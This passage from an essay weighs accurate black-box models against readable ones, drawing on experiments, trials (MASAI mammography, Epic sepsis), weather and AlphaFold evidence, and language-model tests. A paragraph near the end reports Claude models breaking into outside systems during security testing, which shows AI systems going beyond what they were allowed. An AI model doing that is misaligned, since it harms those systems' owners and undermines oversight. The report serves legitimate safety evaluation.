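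This harm depends on the design of the display. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and the difference between the readable model and the black box disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, the difference returned but essentially vanished when a message warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment. A hospital could add such warnings, but in these experiments they only removed the readable model's disadvantage, and being able to read the model never helped people catch its large mistakes.

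The evidence comes from laypeople, one kind of model and a few odd apartments, most of which the researchers invented. Doctors using a model in their own field might do better. Reading the model also helped the researchers, who could see from its large coefficient for bathrooms which apartments it would get wrong. This supports Caruana's use of readable models, in which specialists study the model before anyone relies on it. It gives much less support to the idea that a busy user will find the same flaw while making a single decision.

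### Understanding a model and agreeing to use it

People may not find an interpretable model easier to understand. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this with 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person saw one black-box model and one interpretable model, which predicted either which students would fail or which houses would sell for at least $645,000. They then guessed the model's output for one case and named its most important input.

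There was no significant difference between the two kinds of model on either task, and people rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree picked the input at the top as the most important, whether or not it was. The comparison favored the black boxes, since every model came with a list of how much each input mattered. Each person also did each task only once per model, and some misunderstood the question about the most important input. The result is about whether people can anticipate a model's output, which is different from knowing when it is wrong.

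Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether people would rather use a model they can read. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with a generalized additive model, and showed its curves to about half of them. Among those who had to decide in advance whether to use the model, 63.9% of people who saw the curves chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who did not. The average error was 108.8 bicycles with the curves and 115.9 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would need 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect of this size.

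Letting people adjust the predictions had a much larger effect. When they could change each one by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they could change nothing. Their average error also fell, from 128.3 to 109.5. The model's own average error was about 80, so people in every group would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. If doctors are ignoring an accurate black box, a hospital could try giving them some control over its output before switching to a less accurate model. But the task was easy and low-stakes, so doctors might react differently.

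Evidence from a workplace is less favourable to interpretable models. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, ran a field experiment at a large fashion company, where staff decided how many products to send to each store. When staff felt very uncertain, they accepted more advice from a black-box model than from an interpretable one that performed similarly, and they made better decisions with the black-box model.

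Interviews with 14 employees suggested that staff rejected the readable model's advice because they thought they understood the process better than they did, which the researchers call "overconfident troubleshooting". The interviews also suggested that people accept an unreadable model more easily if respected colleagues have helped to develop and test it. Such endorsement could explain part of the result, and another company might not see the same effect.

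### Clinicians and biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 hospital clinicians to receive predictions with explanations and 231 to receive predictions alone. The clinicians assessed nine prepared cases of acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

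Jabbour and colleagues found that diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and its explanations than without AI. This gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it does not show that the explanations helped. With a systematically biased model, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and explanations did not mitigate the harm.

These were post-hoc explanations based on medical images, so the result is evidence against adding explanations to a black box as a safeguard. It is less relevant to a scorecard that doctors can check line by line. The clinicians also judged prepared cases instead of treating patients on a ward, where they could have ordered another test.

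*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reports an experiment that separated the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its predictions, and then with explanations as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%, respectively. Most of the improvement came from the predictions, and the further gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

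*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one with more encouraging results. The researchers varied whether the AI's advice was correct, and clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But the review also reports over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. A hospital would therefore have to test explanations on its own task and include some incorrect advice in the test.

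### When the model is better than the person

Steinle's question usually concerns a black box that is also more accurate than the person using it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

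People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Providing an explanation made no significant difference.

In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, users are less likely to correct a model well when it is much better at the task than they are.

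In the hotel experiment, people with the AI improved by 14 points, about 78% of the 18 points they would have gained by always following it. Doctors may behave differently, but if those in the earlier hospital achieved the same share of the possible improvement, their error rate would fall from 25% to about 13.3% with the black box and about 21.1% with the scorecard. Doctors with the final say would make more errors than the black box alone, but far fewer than they would with the scorecard.

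These are averages over very different tasks. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about other arrangements. Most of the experiments also took place outside real workplaces and could not measure benefits such as a patient's ability to question a doctor.

In an update for generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers and found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That finding is exploratory, because experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers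 checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the update cannot show whether a scorecard would help doctors more than a black box.

### Varying accuracy and interpretability separately

Most of these experiments kept the models' performance equal or nearly equal so that interpretability was the only difference. This is good design, but it leaves out the performance gap that Steinle asked about. Bell and colleagues found such a gap when the models made predictions about houses. Among the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, 85% of the best black box's picks were correct, compared with 78% of the best interpretable model's. But the participants saw a different black box, a random forest that also scored 78%.

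Jabbour and colleagues varied both the quality of the model and whether it came with explanations. Explanations did not help clinicians correct for a biased model, which suggests that it is risky to accept a worse model in the hope that its users will correct it. A more direct test would randomly assign doctors to use either an accurate black box or a less accurate scorecard, then compare their final decisions.

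Doctors would have to correct many of the scorecard's errors to match the black box's accuracy. In the hospital example, the scorecard is right about 8,000 of every 10,000 patients and wrong about 2,000. If doctors wrongly overruled it on 5% of the 8,000, they would add 400 errors. They would then have to catch 1,400 of the original 2,000, or 70%, to bring the total down to the black box's 1,000. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that reading the model did not help people catch large errors.

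A survey can vary the two properties more easily. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of hiring systems. It randomly varied several features of the systems, including whether applicants got an explanation, whether a human made the decision, and whether the system wrongly rejected about 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. This design can separate how much people value an explanation from how much they value fewer mistakes. But it measures which system people say they would prefer, not how well anyone would decide with it.

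### What people choose when they must give one up

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put this choice to two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, whom the organisers selected to resemble the English population. Over five days in February 2019, the jurors heard from experts, discussed four uses of AI and voted for one of three systems in each. The more accurate a system was, the less it explained.

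| Use | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

For health care, the jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy. One wrote that "the explanation comes secondary to accuracy", because treatment depends on a correct diagnosis. In the other two cases, jurors who wanted explanations said they help people improve their prospects and make biases in the system easier to find. Kidneys are scarce, and Babic and colleagues had suggested giving up some accuracy for fair procedures when allocating scarce resources, but 33 of the 36 jurors did not want to do this for kidneys. Many of them were thinking about failed transplants and wasted kidneys.

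The two juries had 36 members in total, too few to represent a country, and they disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the middle system, while the Manchester jury split equally among the three. The organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the options clear, so the votes don't measure how many extra errors jurors would accept in return for an explanation.

Larger surveys also found a preference for accuracy, but a weaker one. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one, 261 people rated how important an explanation was for systems with accuracies from 60% to 90%. The average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every accuracy level, and was only slightly lower for the more accurate systems.

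People's answers changed when they had to choose between accuracy and explanation. In two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants moved a slider between a completely accurate system that explained nothing and a completely explainable one that was not accurate at all. On average they leaned towards accuracy, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so many answers probably leaned the other way. In the earlier studies, high stakes had made people rate explanations as more important, but here they made the preference for accuracy slightly stronger. This is a problem for Singh and colleagues' proposal to require interpretable models for the most dangerous decisions, if they justify it by what the public wants.

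The slider's ends were unrealistic, since nobody would deploy a system with no accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of "mistakes", which may have made it sound more important.

In other surveys, respondents have valued explanations more than performance, even in medicine. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* asked 596 people in Singapore to choose between systems that differed in six ways, and calculated how much each feature influenced their choices. Who was responsible for the decision had the most influence, at 31.5% of the total. Explainability came second, at 27.7%, ahead of whether the AI outperformed doctors. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a similar survey of dermatology patients, in which explainability had a weight of 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%.

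These percentages depend on which systems participants are offered. If every system in a survey is between 90% and 92% accurate, accuracy will hardly affect anyone's choice, but it may be the main factor if the range is 60% to 95%. Participants in such surveys may also see systems that are both accurate and explainable, an option the jurors did not have. The survey results therefore do not contradict the jury results, and neither establishes a fixed amount of accuracy that people will give up for an explanation.

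### Why a preference does not define trustworthiness

The jurors who chose the unexplained system for stroke believed it was more accurate than doctors because the organisers told them so. A hospital has to find out whether a real system is that accurate, and it cannot do so by holding a vote. If preferences defined trustworthiness, a model could become trustworthy when a survey switched from ratings to a forced choice, even though the model made the same errors as before. Majority support for explanations would not make an explainable model trustworthy either, since people can prefer a readable scorecard that is usually wrong.

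Preferences are more useful for deciding what a trust contract should require. If stroke patients mainly want a correct diagnosis, the contract can set a strict limit on errors and leave out explanations. If defendants need reasons they can challenge, the contract has to require them, and a system that gives none fails to meet it, however accurate the system is. Evidence about the system then has to show whether it meets those terms.

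Eight of the 36 jurors wanted the most accurate system in criminal justice, even though it explained nothing. If a court followed the largest group of jurors and chose the fully explained system, some defendants would be harmed by errors that the more accurate system would have avoided.

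## Trials and operating records of black-box systems

The jurors in Manchester and Coventry could take the unexplained system's accuracy as given, but a hospital buying a real system needs evidence of it. The strongest evidence comes from use, either in a randomised trial or from a long record of outputs checked against what happened. Under computational reliabilism, both are grounds for believing the outputs of a system that nobody understands.

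### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial in Sweden, which tested whether AI could replace many of the second readings. The trial used Transpara, commercial software that is both secret and too complex to follow. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The readers could see the score, and after looking at the images they could switch on marks that showed suspicious areas. Radiologists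 made every decision to call a woman back for more tests.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The mammogram readers missed some of these cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues reported the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

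| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The true effect could therefore be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would count as "non-inferior", and the whole interval is below that limit. The trial did not establish any reduction in interval cancers,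 although the news site ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

The counts also don't show how much the extra detection helps. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at that next screening, later, or never. Finding a tumour two years early could save a life if it is dangerous, but leads to needless treatment if it would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report no increase in the mildest grade of in situ cancer, which has not spread into surrounding tissue. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Measuring the benefit would take longer follow-up, ideally including deaths.

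The trial tested radiologists and the software together. The radiologists were told to call back every woman in the highest-scoring 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. A clinic that let Transpara make these decisions by itself therefore could not rely on the trial's false-alarm rate. For a clinic that follows the trial's procedure, testing the two together is an advantage, because the results already include any mistakes radiologists make when they see a score without reasons.

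### The next version and the next clinic

Transpara's version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the main result for version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 stored examinations from Norway. Version 2.1 was better overall, with an AUC of 0.928 for cancers found at screening or within two years, compared with 0.908 for version 1.7. It also gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%.

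Version 1.7 gave the top score to 90 of the 200 interval cancers and version 2.1 gave it to 89. But 24 cancers lost the top score in the update and 23 gained it, so the versions differed on 47 of the 200. Under MASAI's rules, the 24 women whose cancers lost the top score would have gone from two readers to one. Eleven cancers that radiologists had found at screening also lost the top score, and Larsen and colleagues found no obvious explanation for the changes.

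The trial's results no longer apply exactly to the updated product, but this doesn't suggest that a clinic should refuse the update, since the newer version will probably find more cancers. Running both versions on stored images is an inexpensive way to estimate the difference, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. Larsen and colleagues, for example, could not tell how many more women would be called back.

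Even the same version of Transpara can behave differently at another site. Its maker had set it to give the top score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but version 1.7 gave that score to 7.2% in the Swedish trial and 10.1% in Norway. The Norwegian clinics used mammography machines from a different manufacturer and had patients from a narrower age range, and either difference could be the cause. A score of 10 evidently means something slightly different in the two countries, though the effect on workload would be small, at about 30 extra readings per 1,000 women.

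The benefit of AI may depend on how a clinic uses it. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to the reading process raised cancer detection by only 4–5%. Detection rose more in their own trial, MASAI, and they suggest that different software, or the way the trial gave radiologists access to its output, could explain the difference.

The trial also provides almost no direct evidence about whether AI helps or harms women with a moderate inherited risk. Only 113 of its more than 100,000 participants came for yearly screening because of such a risk, and the readers found no cancers among them in either group.

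### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis before outside researchers had adequately tested it. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the model in 2018 and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

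Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which about 12% involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to find one whose treatment the model might have improved.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from the definition of success. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model had learned to predict when doctors would notice sepsis, although doctors sometimes miss it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded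 scores from after a doctor had acted. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Epic's evidence therefore supported a different trust contract from the one hospitals needed.

Other hospitals had similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled measurements from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65, with sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

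The gap between the performance a developer reports and the performance researchers find varies by model, so a hospital cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's model for predicting when patients will deteriorate had a pooled AUC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic reported. Epic's model for end-of-life care had a pooled AUC of 0.76, well below the reported 0.89.

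The first sepsis model was a black box only because its formula was secret. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a penalised logistic regression, a type of model that people can often read, and lists its use of antibiotics as an input among the possible reasons for its poor performance. Its failure is therefore an argument against secrecy, not complexity. If Epic had published the formula, a doctor could have noticed from the antibiotic input, before any hospital used the model, that it relied partly on doctors' own suspicions.

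The second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, is secret and, because it uses boosted trees, also too complex to follow. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version was better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

This looks like the performance gap that Steinle described, but the newer model had other advantages. Each hospital had tuned it on its own past patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic had also trained it on the clinical definition of sepsis that Wong, Currey and colleagues used to score it, but had trained the old version on billing codes. A logistic regression with the same tuning and definition might have closed much of the gap, but the study did not include one.

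The new version also needs checking at each site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. In Michigan, the researchers left out 30% of the patients with sepsis because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

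A model's record becomes harder to interpret once staff start acting on its alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers' definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders. The alert could therefore help a patient meet the definition, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. Their study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

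A model can stay in use despite clear evidence that it fails. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the model's first version.

### Weather forecasts and their scores

Weather forecasters have a much better record to work with, because every day they can compare forecasts from all over the world with the weather that followed. For a single number such as temperature, they often measure accuracy with the root mean square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. Many forecasts are probabilities, which forecasters get by running a model dozens of times with small variations. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble. If 15 of 50 runs go above 40°C, the forecast probability of exceeding 40°C is 30%.

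One way to score a probability p is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of a heat record is 30%. A forecaster who says 30% averages 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. One who exaggerates and says 60% averages 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30. The score therefore rewards honest probabilities. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same for the whole range of possible temperatures.

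By such measures, machine-learned models now often beat models based on physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its own machine-learned model, AIFS, in February 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. The US weather agency NOAA introduced similar models in December 2025. It said the main one needs 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based equivalent. NOAA also reported that this model predicts cyclone tracks better at longer range but predicts intensity less well. Both agencies kept their physics-based models running.

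The physics-based models are not interpretable in the way scorecards are. Scientists understand the equations of atmospheric motion behind them, but a forecast takes too many calculations for anyone to follow by hand. Understanding the equations still gives forecasters some reason to trust the model in new conditions, because the equations stay the same when a temperature passes the local record. A machine-learned model has only past weather to learn from. Most such models also depend partly on physics, because they start each forecast from a physics-based system's estimate of the current weather.

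### Record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models' good average scores carry over to unprecedented weather. They compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, HRES, with three leading AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. For each place and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, then looked for later cases that broke these records. Counting each place and time separately, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

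Over the whole year, most of the AI models predicted temperature better than HRES, and all of them predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES was better at almost every lead time, especially in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the models behaved as if their predictions had a soft cap. The AI models also tended to miss the same events, so a second AI model would be a poor check on the first.

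The study shows that good average performance can hide weakness in rare cases, but two later papers dispute the cause of that weakness. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI models in the test had learned to minimise squared error, which makes them forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. Such a model will always forecast 39°C, below the record, even if it has correctly learned that there is an even chance of breaking it. A single run of a physics-based model will produce either 36°C or 42°C, so such models will forecast records about as often as they occur.

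This explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but not why HRES had smaller errors on them. On days that reach 42°C, the average is wrong by 3°C. The single run is right half the time and wrong by 6°C otherwise, so its root mean square error is larger, at about 4.2°C.

The data that researchers treat as the truth may be part of the answer. Weather stations do not cover the whole world, so researchers usually score forecasts against a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the AI models against one reconstruction, ERA5, and HRES against its own starting conditions. When they used a single reference for both, they chose the one based on HRES. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Beyond the record* for forecasts two days ahead. On heat and cold records, the AI models had smaller errors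 than HRES when scored against ERA5, but larger errors when scored against HRES's own data. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference, so that weakness of the AI models seems less likely to result from the choice of reference.

The fairest test compares ensembles with ensembles. Wessel and colleagues did this for heat over land in 2022, comparing two AI systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, both raw and after a standard statistical correction.

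| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Observed records for each one forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The first column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead, and the improvements are for three days ahead. Both AI systems did better than the physics-based ensemble, and their probabilities were close to the actual frequency of records. The statistical correction removed most of the complete misses but forecast too many records.

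Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles for the same year, up to ten days ahead. All four scored better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference. Results for wind were mixed, and one small AI model scored 29% worse two days ahead. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records two days ahead came from giving lower probabilities to records that did not occur. This is useful, since false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, but it does not make the model better at predicting the records that do occur.

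A third paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), applied the same correction to the forecasts of all the models that Zhang and colleagues had compared. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. So the claim that AI models in general cannot forecast unprecedented weather no longer holds, although some still have trouble with wind.

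Even so, the most extreme events, which matter most, remain hard to test because even the field with the most data has very little on them. Van Velthoven and colleagues looked for heat that broke the local record by at least twice the usual year-to-year variation. In 2022 they found 28 cases on land, counting each place and time separately, so neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave.

### AlphaFold's confidence scores

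AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, estimates its own accuracy. It gives each amino acid, the building block of proteins, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the predicted structure around it should match an experiment. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence, and those below 50 often mark parts of a protein that have no fixed shape.

AlphaFold's confidence score tracks error fairly well. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, compared predicted with actual accuracy for 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76. A biologist can therefore use the high-confidence parts of a structure and ignore the rest without knowing how AlphaFold produced it. A doctor using a black-box model would want a similar score to identify patients for whom its predictions are less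 reliable.

The score misleads when people read more into it than it measures. It is local, so both halves of a protein can score above 90 even if AlphaFold has placed them at the wrong angle to each other. A separate score covers their relative position. Some proteins also switch between two shapes, and a confident prediction of one does not reveal that the other exists. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions with experimental data, found that some very confident parts were wrong, and recommends treating the predictions as hypotheses. That is practical in a laboratory, where a biologist can run an experiment before relying on a structure, but a doctor often has to treat a patient before any check is possible.

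### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes accept a black box's output without trusting the black box. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof, which OpenAI published in September 2026, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

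Nobody needs to know how the agents found the proof, because a computer program has checked it. Every step is written in a formal language, and the program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The core of such a program can be small enough for experts to inspect. If the agents had made a mistake, the program would have rejected the proof, however convincing it looked.

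People still have to read the theorem, because the checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. Here, readers need to notice the words "under a smooth outside force", because the proof does not cover fluids without one. Reading a statement is much easier than following a long proof, so people can do the checking that the method leaves to them.

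A hospital cannot use the same method to confirm a diagnosis, since no chain of logical steps from a mammogram proves that a woman has cancer. But it can use a simple check for narrower requirements. For example, a short program could block any chemotherapy dose above a fixed limit that a black box recommends. That would prevent the worst overdoses, but not a dose within the limit that is wrong for the patient.

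### Comparing the four fields

| | Speed of feedback | Cost of an error | Coverage of rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Days for sepsis, two years for interval cancers | Late or needless treatment, sometimes death | Poor, even in a trial of 100,000 women |
| Weather | Hours to about two weeks | Usually small, but very high if a missed extreme leaves people without warning | Good for ordinary extremes, poor for the largest records |
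| AlphaFold | Confidence score at once, experiment much later | Mostly wasted laboratory work, if an experiment follows | Weak for proteins that change shape |
| Checked proofs | As soon as the checker has run | Low, because the checker rejects faulty proofs | Complete for the theorem as stated |

Only a proof covers every rare case; the other substitutes depend on past examples. Medicine is in the weakest position because its errors do the most harm and its feedback is often slow.

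Fast feedback is useful only if someone collects it. Doctors usually learn within days whether a patient has sepsis, yet the Michigan study appeared three years after Epic released its model. Weather services avoid this delay by routinely scoring every forecast. A hospital could similarly record a new model's scores without showing them to staff, which would also keep the model's alerts from influencing the diagnoses used to evaluate them.

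A silent test can be short if it only needs to cover common cases. The University of Michigan recorded 1,345 cases of sepsis in four months of the 2026 study, or about 336 a month. If a model caught 60% of them, one month would be enough to estimate that rate to within about five percentage points. But if one sepsis patient in 200 had a condition that caused the model to make errors, the hospital would expect fewer than two such patients a month and about 20 a year.

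## Tests of language models, which have no interpretable rival

A hospital that wants a sepsis alarm can try a scorecard first, but there is no scorecard for answering questions in ordinary language. The simplest readable model of text is a table of which word usually follows each pair of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the table would need 2.5 billion rows, and it still could not answer a question about a patient's record. Large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, are therefore the purest case of Steinle's problem. Steinle's own data, from TrustLLM and DecodingTrust, came from these models.

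### Writing a contract for a general system

A trust contract is hard to write for a system that people use to draft letters, write software and look up drug doses, because the data can be anything they type. No single standard of success fits every use, since an invented fact does no harm in a short story but could kill a patient in a discharge letter.

One way to avoid this problem is to write a narrow contract for each use. A hospital that uses a language model only to summarise discharge letters could require that at most 1% of summaries name a wrong drug, and have pharmacists check 300 random summaries, as with dose-AI. That evidence would not apply if a doctor asked the same system for a diagnosis.

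Another way is to write requirements that hold for every task, such as that the model does only what its user has authorised and reports truthfully what it did. These are easy to state, but a model may break them only in unusual circumstances. After some Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Claude's developer, Anthropic, searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training. It found four incidents of that severity, involving seven runs. A check of 1,000 random transcripts would almost certainly have missed them all. But when Anthropic recreated the circumstances of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

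### How often models guess

Many contracts would require a model to admit when it does not know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on a broad range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

The rate is 100% for a model that guesses whenever it lacks the answer and 0% for one that always declines. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although it ranks second for both overall capability and factual knowledge. A model can therefore know a great deal and still guess more often than not when it lacks the answer. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' capability index, five points below Astra, and had a slightly lower rate of 55%.

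In an invented test of 1,000 questions, a bold model answers 600 correctly, answers 236 of the rest (59%) wrongly, and declines the others. A cautious model answers only 500 correctly, but answers just 20 of the rest (4%) wrongly. A user would find that 72% of the bold model's answers are right, compared with 96% of the cautious model's. The cautious model is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That would usually be true for a pharmacist with no time to check, but not for someone collecting ideas.

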